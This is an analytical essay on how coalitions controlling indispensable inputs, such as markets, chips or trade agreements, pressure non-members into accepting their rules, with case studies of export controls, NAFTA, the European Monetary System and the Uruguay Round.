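# Can a coalition controlling an indispensable input impose rules on non-members?

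## What it means to bind a state that never agreed

A group of states or firms sometimes controls something others cannot do without, such as a large consumer market, nuclear fuel, insurance for oil tankers or advanced computer chips. If its members act together, they can grant access only to those who follow the group's rules. Governments have used this leverage to rewrite world trade law, protect the ozone layer, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and, since 2022, limit who can build powerful artificial intelligence. Each case raises the question of when a country will obey rules it never accepted, and for how long.

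The coalition is the group that controls the input and sets the terms. An outsider is any state or firm that has not agreed to the coalition's rules. The input is indispensable if an outsider cannot replace it soon at a bearable cost. The limits on time and cost matter because a rich enough country can replace almost anything given a couple of decades.

### The rule on third states

A coalition cannot bind non-members simply by making a treaty. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code on how states make treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third state", meaning any state that is not a party, without that state's consent. Article 35 sets a stricter test for obligations, requiring that the parties intended the provision to create one and that the third state accepts it expressly and in writing.

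The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) traces the rule that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent to a Roman maxim about contracts, but bases it on the sovereignty and independence of states. The Commission's members disagreed about whether a treaty can by itself give an outside state a right, but they were unanimous that the rule has no exception for obligations.

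An article of the Treaty of Versailles dealt with the customs-free zones along the French side of the Swiss border, and France later argued that the article had abolished them. Switzerland was not a party to the treaty. In a note to France in May 1919, it had acquiesced in the article on certain conditions but refused to agree to the end of the zones. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that the article bound Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it in the note, so the French argument failed.

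When an outsider does accept, the Commission reasoned, it makes in effect a second agreement with the treaty's parties, and its duty comes from that second agreement. (A treaty rule can also spread through custom, if states in general come to treat it as law, as happened with the Hague Conventions on land warfare. But then custom is what binds them.)

The third-state rule protects an outsider from duties it has not accepted, but does not entitle it to anyone's market or machines. A coalition can therefore leave the outsider legally free to refuse and offer it the input in return for a signature. If the outsider signs, it has consented, and the rule is satisfied.

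The Vienna Convention only partly supports the objection that consent under that sort of pressure is hardly consent. Article 52 voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter, but it does not mention economic pressure. The conference that adopted the convention also issued a declaration condemning pressure, "whether military, political, or economic", to make a state conclude a treaty (United Nations, 1969). It placed that declaration in its Final Act, not in the convention's articles. So an outsider that signs to keep its supply of fuel or chips has a grievance, but it cannot use Article 52 to escape the agreement.

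However, coalition members' own treaties may limit their freedom to withhold trade. In 1986 the International Court of Justice decided, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached a 1956 commerce treaty with Nicaragua, in part by declaring a general trade embargo in 1985. The judges did not accept Nicaragua's wider argument that the embargo and earlier cuts in aid and trade amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs, so the ruling against the embargo rested on a specific promise to trade.

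### Three tools and two kinds of outsider

A coalition can make access conditional in three ways, and a government acting alone can use the same ones.

- It can close a market: in the early 1980s the United States cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent.
- It can withhold a supply: in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
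- It can attach conditions that follow a good after sale: in 2023 the countries that wanted to pass their German-built Leopard tanks to Ukraine needed Germany's permission first.

The tools serve two aims that are easy to confuse. A target is an outsider that the coalition wants to deny the input. A third country is an outsider that the coalition is content to let have the input if it follows the rules. This term is narrower than the lawyers' "third state".

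*Out of Control* (Teter 2026) describes a case with both a target and a third party. Seagate, a hard drive maker incorporated in Ireland, shipped machines to its factories in Singapore. The machines had been made with controlled American technology, but sending them to Singapore was lawful. Seagate used them to coat the surfaces of disks, and the finished drives were ordinary commercial goods that needed no special licence for most buyers. It then sold drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which was on a US list of restricted buyers. In April 2023 the US Commerce Department announced a $300 million penalty against Seagate. Huawei was the target, since the US wanted to keep the drives away from it. Seagate was in the position of a third country, able to keep using the machines and selling drives to almost everyone as long as it didn't sell to Huawei.

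Showing that a coalition can deny an input to a target takes different evidence from showing that it can make third countries obey its rules. Behaving well would not get the target the input, so the target has every reason to spend heavily on a replacement. A third country has something to gain by complying. The two aims are connected, because if third countries do not obey, the target buys the input through them, and the denial fails however firm the coalition's members are.

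### The outsider's choice

For an outsider with a real offer in front of it, the choice comes down to one comparison. It complies if

C < V − S

where C is what the rule costs it, V is the value of access to the input, and S is the value of its best substitute: its own production, another supplier or a different technology.

Suppose access to a coalition's chips is worth 10 billion dollars a year to some country, and the best alternative chips are worth 4 billion. Following the coalition's rule would cost the country 3 billion in lost business and political embarrassment. Switching to the alternative would cost it 6 billion, so it complies. If the alternative improves until it is worth 8 billion, switching costs only 2 billion and the country refuses, even though the rule costs the same as before and the coalition's chips are as good as ever.

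The country that complied is worse off than it was before the coalition existed, when it had the full 10 billion and no rule to follow. It complied because the old arrangement was no longer available. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls the ability to take that option away "go-it-alone power."

Besides obeying or refusing, the country could accept the terms and quietly break them, for instance by passing chips to a target through an intermediary, which is called diversion. With the original numbers, it would keep 10 billion if nobody noticed and fall back to 4 billion if the coalition found out and cut it off. At even odds of detection, cheating brings an average of 7 billion, the same as honest compliance, and at lower odds of detection it pays better. If the probability of detection is p, the country does better by complying honestly only when C < p(V − S), so a coalition with a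 very strong hold on an input can still fail if it cannot see where the input goes.

Of the terms, the substitute, S, is the one a coalition can do most about in advance, by bringing in the other suppliers. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a paper for the US Congress, gives Congress's reasons for coordinating export controls with allies. Coordination keeps controlled goods from being widely available elsewhere, which holds S down. It also spares American exporters a disadvantage against foreign competitors, which matters because members who lose sales to a rival outside the coalition will want to leave it.

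The quantity V − S is what the outsider would lose from an interruption. The economist Albert O. Hirschman traced power in trade to this kind of loss in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The usual view was that trade made a country powerful by making it richer or better armed. Hirschman added what he called the influence effect, which is the power a government that can stop trade has over any partner the stoppage would hurt. The side that depends less on the trade has more of this power. If a trade flow makes up half of a small country's exports and a fiftieth of a large country's imports, both gain from it, but the small country has much more to lose if it ends. A state could therefore deliberately arrange its trade so that disruptions would hurt its partners. Eichengreen wrote in March 2026 that the book "sank like a stone" and has come back into fashion with the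 study of geoeconomics.

The Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a working paper by the economists David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton, who measured how much political influence a country can gain by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. This suggests that economic size is an unreliable measure of such influence. The finding covers trade as a whole, however, and a country with modest leverage overall may still have a great deal through one product.

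### Claiming authority abroad

A state that blocks imports of a product or keeps its own goods from being exported is acting on its own territory, and nobody doubts its authority to do so, though its trade treaties may restrict it. Its authority is more open to dispute when it regulates what foreigners do with foreign goods abroad. Customary international law lets a state regulate conduct abroad if it has a genuine connection to that conduct. *New Global Corporate Regulatory Power* examines both American export controls and European rules on corporate responsibility against that standard, so the issue is not limited to chips or to the United States.

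Governments usually base the connection on one of a few grounds. Territory covers people, property and conduct inside the borders. Nationality covers a state's own citizens and companies wherever they are. The effects doctrine, which American courts developed in antitrust cases from 1945 onwards, covers foreign conduct with a substantial, direct and reasonably foreseeable effect at home. The protective principle covers foreign conduct directed against a state's security or a few other basic interests. Espionage and counterfeiting currency are the standard examples.

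Jurisdiction claimed through goods and technology fits none of these comfortably. The strongest version is the US foreign direct product rule, which claims control over foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts and never enter the United States. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, called this "the thinnest nexus with the US imaginable" but concluded that the protective principle can in theory justify it, if the United States does more to substantiate its security reasons. A post on the Conflict of Laws blog, *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, argues instead that American export controls on foreign companies abroad appear to violate customary law, as do sanctions whose only link to the United States is a dollar payment cleared through an American bank.

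Teter takes a position between them, arguing that a rule that keeps military goods from military users is lawful, but that the version for listed companies covers almost any product with a chip in it. In theory, it could stop a French firm from selling a robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese computer maker. Teter also notes that in November 2025 Washington suspended an extension of the rule for a year in return for Chinese concessions on rare earth exports, which looks more like bargaining than defence. The vacuum cleaner example seems to me the stronger evidence.

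Rare earths have military uses, so a government could sincerely give up one security measure to protect another. The bargain still matters legally because world trade law, which forbids most restrictions, lets a member do what it considers necessary for its essential security. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that members must invoke that exception in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security interests.

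The third-state rule requires consent, which is clearer for the Leopard tank than for the Seagate drive. A country that buys the tank accepts the re-export clause as a condition of supply, much as an outsider agrees to a treaty obligation under Article 35. A factory owner who bought American equipment may have agreed to no such condition because, as Teter points out, new restrictions can arrive without warning, sometimes years after the technology shipped.

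Legal objections of this sort seldom stop a powerful state. In 1996 the UN General Assembly's *Elimination of coercive economic measures* called for the immediate repeal of laws that impose sanctions on other states' companies, and asked governments not to recognise them. Washington has greatly extended its export rules since then, and Teter finds no international court with both the jurisdiction and the political weight to enforce a judgment against it. The objections have more effect on the outside state, because a government that thinks a rule illegitimate finds it politically harder to obey and has one more reason to pay for a substitute.

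### Four questions for each case

Coalitions tend to describe their rules as successes, and outsiders tend to describe their compliance as voluntary, so neither account is much help in judging whether the rules bind non-members. Four questions are more useful for judging this.

A non-member's signature is weak evidence that it adopted the rule if the goods still reach the target by another route. Changes in its laws, its licensing and what its firms ship are stronger evidence. If the aim was to deny the target the goods, the test is whether the target went without them.

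If a rule places no burden on an outsider, or requires what it already wanted, the outsider will comply without pressure, and its compliance is not evidence of leverage. Whether an outsider would have complied anyway is usually the hardest question to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the coalition's threat. The best evidence comes from outsiders that had resisted the rule and changed course after the threat, or from similar countries that faced different threats.

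When a coalition enforces its rule, its firms lose sales, its officials have to trace goods through intermediaries, and its allies may resent the pressure. Teter adds the risks of retaliation and of foreign buyers growing wary of American technology. These effects can appear long after the rule has achieved its purpose.

*How long did it last?* The threat that makes an outsider comply also makes a substitute worth building, so S tends to rise. A rule that held one year may fail a few years later, even if the coalition is just as determined to enforce it. How much that matters depends on the coalition's goal. Ten years of compliance is enough to get through a ten-year transition but falls far short of a permanent ban.

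## NAFTA and the European Monetary System: the theory of go-it-alone power

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber built a theory of international institutions around go-it-alone power. Founders have this power when they would keep benefiting even if their less satisfied partners left. The theory rests on two cases. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) linked Mexico with the United States and Canada in 1994. The European Monetary System (EMS), which France and West Germany designed largely between themselves in 1978, was a scheme for holding European exchange rates steady.

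### How the status quo disappears

If two of three countries would gain from creating an arrangement even without the third, they go ahead without its agreement. The third can then join or stay out, but it can't return to the situation it had before. If staying out is worse than joining, it joins voluntarily, even though it would have preferred that the other two had done nothing.

The founders can remove the status quo for an outsider without acting against it directly. Suppose the United States charges a 5 per cent tariff on a machine part that Canadian and Mexican factories both sell for 100 dollars. American buyers pay 105 dollars for either. If the United States and Canada then abolish tariffs between themselves, the Canadian part costs 100 dollars and the Mexican part still costs 105. Mexico loses orders even though nobody has raised a tariff against it.

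With invented payoffs, where a higher number is better, the choices look like this:

| Outcome | Founder A | Founder B | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B only | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| All three | 15 | 15 | 8 |

Go-it-alone power requires two conditions. The founders must gain without the outsider (13 instead of 10), and the outsider must prefer the status quo to joining and joining to exclusion (10, then 8, then 6). The outsider then has no leverage, because if it refuses to join, the founders keep their 13 and its own payoff drops to 6.

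The three countries' total rises from 30 to 38 when the outsider joins, so the founders could easily pay it 2 to make up its loss, but they don't need to. *Power and Political Institutions* (Moe, 2005) makes the same point about domestic politics, where winners who can pass a policy without the losers' votes have no incentive to compensate them. The total could also fall. If the founders got 11 each without the outsider and 12 each with it, and the outsider got 2 outside and 4 inside, all three would sign and the total would fall from 30 to 28.

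The effect disappears when the founders need the outsider. Suppose A and B get only 8 each on their own. They might still announce the arrangement, hoping the outsider will think it permanent and join, since it would then prefer 8 to 6. But the outsider knows the founders would rather give up and return to 10 each than stay at 8, so it can wait. To bring it in, the founders have to offer it more than 10, and they can do this because there is 38 to share.

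The condition on the outsider's side can fail too. If exclusion does it little harm, so that it gets 9 outside and 8 inside, it stays out and the founders carry on without it. If it gets 11 inside, it joins gladly, and go-it-alone power plays no part in its decision.

### Do members join because they gain?

Earlier theorists mostly assumed that the outsider was in that last position. Moe credits Robert Keohane with the pioneering version of this view. Keohane accepted that powerful states create institutions to serve themselves, but argued that other states join only because they benefit. In his account, institutions supply information and rules that make deals easier to make and enforce. Stephen Krasner gave power a larger role, arguing in work on telecommunications policy that several deals may each be better for everyone than no deal, and that stronger states have more say over which one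 they adopt. In the table's terms, a weak state might get 11 instead of the nearly 13 that an even split of the 38 would have given it, but it would not fall below 10.

Part of this dispute is about the baseline. Gruber's outsider gains 2 by joining compared with being excluded, so Keohane's claim holds on that baseline, but it loses 2 compared with the world before the founders acted. Moe uses a robbery to show how little calling a choice "voluntary" settles. An economist could describe a victim handing over his wallet as a rational exchange, because he prefers his life to his money. Gruber's cases resemble this only loosely, since a robber threatens something the victim has a right to keep, while two states that drop tariffs between themselves take nothing they owed the outsider. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) states explicitly that nobody bullied or coerced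 Mexico and Canada into NAFTA.

Moe calls Gruber's central idea "both simple and correct" but is more cautious about the cases, because it is hard to calculate what each country expected to gain under alternatives that never happened. An outsider with a payoff of 8 and one with a payoff of 11 would both sign the same treaty, so the treaty alone does not show which payoff a country had. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, also praises Gruber's account of why states join but rejects his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

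The evidence therefore has to come from what governments wanted before the founders moved.

### Mexico after the US–Canada agreement

The United States and Canada concluded a free trade agreement in 1988 that took effect on 1 January 1989. This arrangement worked without Mexico, which satisfies the first condition. Mexico had long refused formal economic integration with the United States, but then asked for a deal of its own. In Gruber's reading, the Mexican government "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the arrangement it entered, but joined to avoid being left behind.

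(Moe lists Canada among NAFTA's founders, while Gruber's paper puts it with the reluctant joiners. Both descriptions can be right. Canada was a founder of the 1988 agreement, but when Washington and Mexico City began planning a deal of their own in 1990, Canada was the one at risk of being left out.)

The best evidence for Mexican reluctance comes from Golob (2003), who has a different theory. *Beyond the Policy Frontier* quotes President Carlos Salinas's speech at Davos on 1 February 1990, in which he said that the development gap between Mexico and the United States made a common market inadvisable for the foreseeable future. Mexico would negotiate with Washington sector by sector and build up its trade with Europe and the Pacific. Yet by the end of March the plan for a free trade agreement was on the front page of the *New York Times*, apparently because one of Salinas's advisers had leaked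 it to hurry the Americans.

Golob also searched the archives of Mexico's commerce ministry and found no study of the free trade option from before February 1990. Officials said in interviews that they commissioned the studies afterwards, to introduce and justify the choice. Private companies had produced almost no studies either. One businessman from Monterrey recalled that his colleagues fell into line like soldiers once the government had decided. So Mexico does not seem to have spent the late 1980s working towards this agreement.

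But the timing also fits Gruber's theory poorly. The US–Canada agreement had been in force for thirteen months when Salinas spoke at Davos. If exclusion from it changed his mind, the effect was long delayed and then came within weeks. Golob argues that integration with the United States had been taboo in Mexico because leaders drew their legitimacy from guarding national independence, and that the taboo broke when an outside shock coincided with a crisis of legitimacy at home.

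A rival reading is that Mexico wanted the agreement for its own sake. Its government had begun opening the economy in the mid-1980s, before the United States and Canada had a deal that could exclude Mexico. A later president could undo those reforms, but once they were part of a treaty with Washington, undoing them would put access to the American market at risk. Investors therefore had more reason to believe the reforms would last. *No Turning Back*, a chapter on North American trade integration, says Mexico sought to lock in market reforms and was willing, in exchange, to give up the concessions that developing countries usually claim in trade talks. In the table, this reading puts Mexico at 11 or 12 inside the agreement.

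Whalley and Hamilton, in *The Intellectual Underpinnings of North American Economic Integration*, report the same motive alongside a defensive one. The smaller partners worried about American anti-dumping cases, which put extra duties on imports judged to be unfairly cheap, and worried even more that US trade policy in general might turn protectionist. This resembles the fear in Gruber's account. But if Congress was likely to close the American market anyway, the status quo was already disappearing before any founders acted, and the agreement insured against its loss. Mexico could then be worse off than in 1985 and still have gained from NAFTA.

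The lock-in reading is also hard to reconcile with the Davos speech, since Mexico's reforms had been under way for years when Salinas ruled out anything beyond sectoral deals. It also raises the question of whose gains count, because a government that ties its successors' hands may be pleased with the treaty while opponents who hoped to reverse the reforms are worse off. Treating Mexico as a single player hides this difference. By the spring of 1990, Mexico clearly preferred joining to exclusion. It is much less certain that Mexico would have preferred the US–Canada agreement never to have existed, as the theory requires.

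### Italy and Britain in 1978

The European case is better documented. After the postwar system of fixed exchange rates broke down, several European governments tried to keep their currencies within 2.25 per cent of each other in an arrangement nicknamed the snake. Britain joined in 1972 and left after six weeks. The Italian lira and the French franc also dropped out, and the snake became, in effect, a group of currencies tied to the German mark.

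The snake was hard on weak currencies because a central bank holds its currency up by selling foreign reserves, which run out, or by raising interest rates, which slows the economy. A central bank with a strong currency holds it down by selling its own money, which it can create. Kaelberer argues in *Money and Power in Europe* that strong-currency states face no reserve constraint, and that this let Germany in particular shape European monetary rules in its favour.

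Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French president, revived the idea in spring 1978. In *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power*, Gruber (1999) argues that Italy and Britain joined "because (and only because)" West Germany and France could go ahead without them. Both would have preferred to keep their currencies floating and would not have signed if that had remained an option. Gruber infers this from the turbulent politics around the negotiations, comparing what the Italian and British governments wanted with what they accepted once the Franco-German scheme was going ahead anyway.

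British documents support the first half of the inference. *The Tentative Alliance* (Bentivoglio, 2016) cites an April 1978 note to Prime Minister James Callaghan. Officials feared a two-tier Community with Britain in the lower tier, and wanted either a scheme Britain could live with or one that failed. A government that hopes a scheme will fail prefers the status quo to it. It also has reason to fear exclusion, because otherwise it would not care much what France and Germany did.

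Britain could not block the European Monetary System (EMS), because it stood outside the European Community's treaties and France and Germany needed no other member's vote. Schmidt and Giscard agreed on their position at a meeting in Hamburg in June. When a minister later demanded that Britain refuse outright, Callaghan wrote on the paper, "we have no veto!" The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Britain & the origin of the EMS* quotes this note and describes Schmidt's private meeting that November with the council of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Schmidt told the council that the scheme was meant to stabilise relations between the Community's two core countries. He expected Britain to join eventually and thought the others should find a way for it to do so without losing face.

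Italy's position was more mixed. Its consumer prices were rising by almost 13 per cent a year, against about 2 per cent in West Germany, and a currency losing value that fast can't hold a fixed rate for long. Paolo Baffi, the governor of the Bank of Italy, told British ministers in July that Italy could enter with too weak a currency or stay out and suffer the consequences, which is almost exactly the choice Gruber describes. But the officials and ministers studying the plan favoured joining in principle, as long as richer members transferred substantial resources to Italy. Renato Ruggiero of the foreign ministry thought staying out would mark Italy as unwilling to be a fully European country.

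*Creating Stability* (Aspinwall 2000) reports that scholars have also applied the lock-in argument to membership of the European Monetary System, especially Italy's. A government that wanted lower inflation but was too weak to impose it could use the exchange rate as an outside constraint and share the blame for the pain. Business pressure explains Italy's membership less well, because the main employers' federation opposed joining until November 1978, after the government had come out in favour.

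In December Italy failed to get the transfers it had asked for, hesitated briefly and joined anyway. It won a looser limit for the lira, 6 per cent instead of 2.25. Founders who can go it alone may still make concessions like this, because they do better with the outsider in. In the table they gain 2 each when it joins, and if they are unsure how much it minds exclusion, they may give up some of that gain to make sure it joins. The EMS also allowed members to adjust their exchange rates from time to time. Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, suggests that loose terms like these also keep the losers from attacking the arrangement later, when an election might put them in a position to do damage.

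It was hard for anyone to know what joining the European Monetary System was worth. The rules obliged central banks to defend weak currencies, so in principle the Bundesbank would have to buy lire and francs. Its president, Otmar Emminger, wanted a written assurance that it could stop in a severe crisis. Schmidt refused to put this in writing because of how it would look in a French or Italian newspaper, but he told the bank's council that he agreed. French officials learned of Emminger's letter in 1992. Italy had joined a system whose main creditor had privately reserved the right to stop supporting weak currencies, so even Italy's own 1978 estimate of its gains would be unreliable.

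### Britain stays out, comes in and leaves

In October 1978 a British cabinet committee secretly decided to keep sterling out of the exchange rate mechanism, the part of the EMS that set limits on currency movements. When the system began in March 1979, the other eight members of the Community joined in full. Britain, whose government had the clearest record of wishing the scheme did not exist, joined its arrangements for pooling reserves but stayed out of the mechanism, which was the part that mattered.

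The theory requires a country to prefer the status quo to joining, and joining to exclusion. Neither Britain's nor Italy's record in 1978 clearly shows this full ordering. Britain liked the status quo best, but it preferred exclusion to joining. The Treasury and the Bank of England had argued in July that staying out would expose sterling to renewed pressure. Callaghan thought the deflationary effect of membership would be worse, and he had a divided party and an election ahead. Italy preferred joining to exclusion, but there is less evidence that it would have preferred no scheme at all.

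Aspinwall doubts that economic circumstances can explain the difference between Italy and Britain, since both had high inflation and weak currencies. He attributes it to domestic politics instead. Centrist parties favoured stable exchange rates, parties further to the left and right opposed them, and political institutions gave centrists control of the decision in Italy but not in Britain. Gruber could accept much of this, because a payoff is only what the people in office think an outcome is worth. But then an observer can't infer from the size of the bloc how much a country would lose by being excluded.

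Margaret Thatcher's government took sterling into the Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990. This matches Schmidt's prediction and fits a version of Gruber's theory in which exclusion becomes more harmful as a bloc becomes established. But the eleven-year wait is hard to explain. Aspinwall notes that Britain kept refusing to join even as its trade came to resemble its neighbours', which should have made staying out more harmful. Without a measure of that harm from before the decision, the theory is consistent with Britain joining in 1979, in 1990 or never.

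On 16 September 1992 currency traders sold sterling faster than the Bank of England could buy it, and the government withdrew from the Exchange Rate Mechanism after announcing two interest rate rises in one day. The lira left at the same time. Italy returned in 1996, when Europe was preparing a single currency and exclusion would have meant missing it. Britain never returned. It had left partly because it could not hold the rate, so its exit is weak evidence that ministers had come to prefer exclusion. Its decision not to go back is better evidence that Britain could manage outside the mechanism.

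Britain could stay out of the European Monetary System's exchange-rate mechanism in 1979, and leave it in 1992, because the founders had not really taken away the option of a floating pound. Outside the mechanism, Britain lost influence over European monetary affairs and some protection from speculators, and different governments valued these differently. Mexico had no comparable option because it could not by itself restore a US market in which its Canadian rivals paid the same tariff. A coalition's go-it-alone power therefore depends on how much of the status quo outsiders can keep.

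### Exclusion from a benefit and denial of a supply

In both of Gruber's cases, the founders built something new, and outsiders suffered as a side effect. A coalition that withholds fuel or chips, by contrast, stops a trade that already benefits both sides. This changes the first condition. Suppose two countries sell an outsider a product it needs, and each of the three starts with a payoff of 10. If the two cut the outsider off, it falls to 3, but they lose its business and fall to 8 each. If it accepts their rule and keeps buying, it gets 8 and they get 11 each.

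The sellers, like founders who need the outsider, are worse off carrying out their threat than dropping it. The outsider may therefore decide to wait, even though it still prefers 8 to 3 and the threat looks like an even stronger case of go-it-alone power. The threat is credible only if the sellers value the denial itself, usually for security reasons, more than the sales they lose.

Gruber's outsiders could always join, but a target cannot, so the bottom row of the table does not apply to it. Gruber's model also treats the payoff from exclusion as fixed once the founders have acted, which leaves out the outsider's search for a substitute.

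## The Uruguay Round: leaving the old trade agreement to remake it

In 1990 American trade negotiators planned to leave the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that had governed most trade outside the communist world since 1948, and sign a nearly identical treaty with stricter terms of entry. They intended to take away the status quo that outsiders preferred, which Gruber's founders had done as a side effect.

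The GATT's most-favoured-nation rule required a member that lowered a tariff for one country to lower it for every other member. Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, describes how poorer members benefited. The large economies exchanged tariff cuts with each other and had little interest in small markets, so a developing country could keep its own tariffs high and still receive the cuts. (Steinberg, now a law professor, helped to devise the American plan as a government lawyer, so the account is well informed but not detached.)

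The idea of pulling in reluctant countries is older than the GATT. Lamp (2013), in *Lawmaking in the Multilateral Trading System*, traces it to talks in 1945 between American, British and Canadian officials, who wanted to negotiate tariffs first among a small group of major traders. Harry Hawkins, one of the Americans, expected that other countries "might be more or less obliged to adhere" afterwards. One proposal would have let outsiders enjoy the group's tariff cuts for a trial period, then taken the cuts away from any country that had made none of its own. Once a country was inside the GATT, however, the most-favoured-nation rule protected it from losing the cuts in this way.

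### Codes that bound only their signers

By the 1970s tariffs on manufactured goods had fallen far, and the large economies turned their attention to other barriers, such as subsidies, technical standards and government purchasing. Changing the GATT to cover these was hard because an amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members and then bound only those who had accepted it. A change to the most-favoured-nation rule required acceptance by every member. Patterson and Patterson (1994), in *The Road from GATT to MTO*, explain that this is why the Tokyo Round of negotiations, which ended in 1979, produced separate agreements, called codes, that each government could choose whether to sign.

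Most developing countries did not sign the Tokyo Round codes, which they had played little part in writing. Most delegations first saw the codes on civil aircraft and anti-dumping duties at the meeting that closed the round, and Malaysia's delegate complained that a few developed countries had negotiated them in private.

The countries that drafted the codes wanted to keep the benefits for those who signed. In response, developing countries secured a decision by the GATT's members in November 1979 that the codes did not affect the existing rights of countries outside them. India soon tested this decision after the United States put extra duties on Indian industrial fasteners to offset subsidies, without first checking whether the imports had harmed American producers. The subsidies code required that check, but the United States refused to apply the code to India. As Lamp recounts in *The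 club approach to multilateral trade lawmaking*, India took the matter to the GATT, relying partly on the 1979 decision, and the United States gave in.

A country that refused a code therefore kept nearly all the market access it would have had by signing. In the earlier comparison, S was almost as large as V, so even a rule that imposed little burden was not worth accepting. American officials called this the free-rider problem. They could make the codes more attractive by offering countries something in return for signing, or they could make refusal more damaging.

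### How the "single undertaking" changed its meaning

The next negotiation, the Uruguay Round, began at Punta del Este in 1986. The United States wanted it to cover services, investment and intellectual property as well as goods. India and Brazil resisted, and the launch declaration kept services on a separate track and left ministers to decide at the end how to put the results into force. According to two European Community (EC) negotiators whom Lamp cites, the EC privately told India and Brazil in April 1989 that an intellectual property agreement would not necessarily become part of the GATT's legal texts. With that assurance, they agreed to negotiate on patents.

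The 1986 declaration also described the talks as "a single undertaking", which at the time meant that all subjects should advance together. The Europeans used the principle to stop the farm talks from getting ahead of the rest, and Latin American governments used it in 1988 to hold up other subjects until the farm talks progressed. Andrew Stoler, an American negotiator who later promoted a different reading, has written that nobody in 1986 took the phrase to mean that every country must accept every agreement. By 1994, Patterson and Patterson explained it that way, as a choice between all the results and nothing.

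The new reading came out of discussions in the office of the US Trade Representative from late 1989 onwards, which Lamp reconstructs from interviews with the officials involved. One option was to ask for a waiver so that only signers would get the new agreements' benefits. Another was to amend the GATT and then expel members that rejected the amendment, but two-thirds of the members would have to accept the amendment, and enough of them would then have to vote for the expulsions. Under the boldest option, which needed no votes, the United States, the EC, Japan and Canada (the Quad) would leave the GATT and join a new version that included all the new agreements. Any other country could join on the same terms. The officials called this option "the power play" and worried mainly that it would poison relations with developing countries.

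The EC and Canada were meanwhile proposing a new trade organisation to house the various agreements. The American delegate objected that creating an organisation could not make any country accept an obligation it did not want. Leaving the GATT could make countries accept such obligations. When American officials presented their plan to do this to the rest of the Quad in July 1990, the EC was more receptive than they had expected. The officials also pointed out that the Quad would not have to offer concessions to other countries, since those countries would have to join whatever the four agreed.

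### The October papers

The plan became visible in Geneva that autumn, when the United States and the EC circulated informal papers on how to conclude the round. *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform* (Raghavan, 1990) reported on both in October. The American paper proposed a successor to the GATT called the Integrated Trade Accord. The EC preferred to put the results into a single protocol in which accepting any part meant accepting the whole, with government purchasing as the exception. It thought that leaving the GATT at that stage would be unwise and distract from the substance. But if too few countries accepted the results, the EC wrote, it might return to the idea of withdrawing and use it "as a leverage" to get the balance it wanted.

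Raghavan plainly opposed the plan, but the report quotes the EC paper directly and appeared while the outcome was still open. It is therefore good evidence that the two governments intended the pressure, and that this explanation wasn't added later. Steinberg's 2009 essay dates the decision by Washington and Brussels to use the power play to 1991, while Lamp writes that the EC welcomed the idea in July 1990. The October paper helps reconcile these dates, because it suggests that the EC accepted the all-or-nothing principle first and was still holding the option of leaving the old agreement in reserve.

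Many developing countries had expected to repeat their Tokyo Round strategy. Some of their diplomats told Raghavan privately that they had stayed out of the talks on the new subjects because they could decline to sign at the end. The single undertaking took that choice away after most of the four years scheduled for negotiation had passed.

The plan required the United States and the EC to agree. Ministers met in Brussels in December 1990 to finish the round, but the talks broke down, mainly because the two disagreed over European farm support. Raghavan concluded in *Uruguay Round* (1990), a report on the collapse, that no major trading power was strong enough to force its will on the others. The Americans and Europeans later settled much of their farm dispute between themselves and presented the result to everyone else, a method they then used on other subjects.

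In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the GATT's director-general, put forward a complete 436-page draft. It proposed a new organisation whose members would have to accept everything except four Tokyo Round agreements, on aircraft, government purchasing, dairy products and beef. The United States was the only participant to oppose the organisation strongly. It objected, among other things, that a majority of members could adopt interpretations of the treaties that would bind the rest, and it insisted on consensus.

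### What refusal would have cost

Negotiators finished the round in December 1993, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened on 1 January 1995. Moore (1996), in *The Decisions Bridging the GATT 1947 and the WTO Agreement*, notes that they concluded the round with an entirely new treaty, the WTO agreement, instead of amending the GATT. The new treaty included GATT 1994, which reproduced the old agreement with some additions. Under one clause of the treaty, GATT 1994 is "legally distinct" from the original, GATT 1947.

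That clause separated the old promise from the new one. Under GATT 1947, the United States had to offer India its lowest tariffs regardless of India's position on patents, but under GATT 1994 it had to offer them only to countries that had accepted the patent agreement and the rest of the package. Leaving the old agreement was easy because governments had only ever applied it provisionally and each could stop on sixty days' notice, as the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement* explains. The manoeuvre therefore took away a benefit that non-consenting states had been entitled to, without imposing any obligation on them.

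In September 1994 the United States still intended to leave GATT 1947 on the day the WTO began. Raghavan (1994) reported that the other Quad members were uneasy, because countries whose parliaments had not yet ratified would have no multilateral agreement covering their trade with the biggest markets. In December the governments agreed to let the two systems overlap for a year, with a possible extension of one more, and then end GATT 1947. During the overlap, WTO members would give their new tariff cuts only to one another (Raghavan, *WTO's Startoff Date Officially Set*, 1994). Fifty countries had already ratified or passed the necessary laws, and the director-general expected about a hundred to be members by the start.

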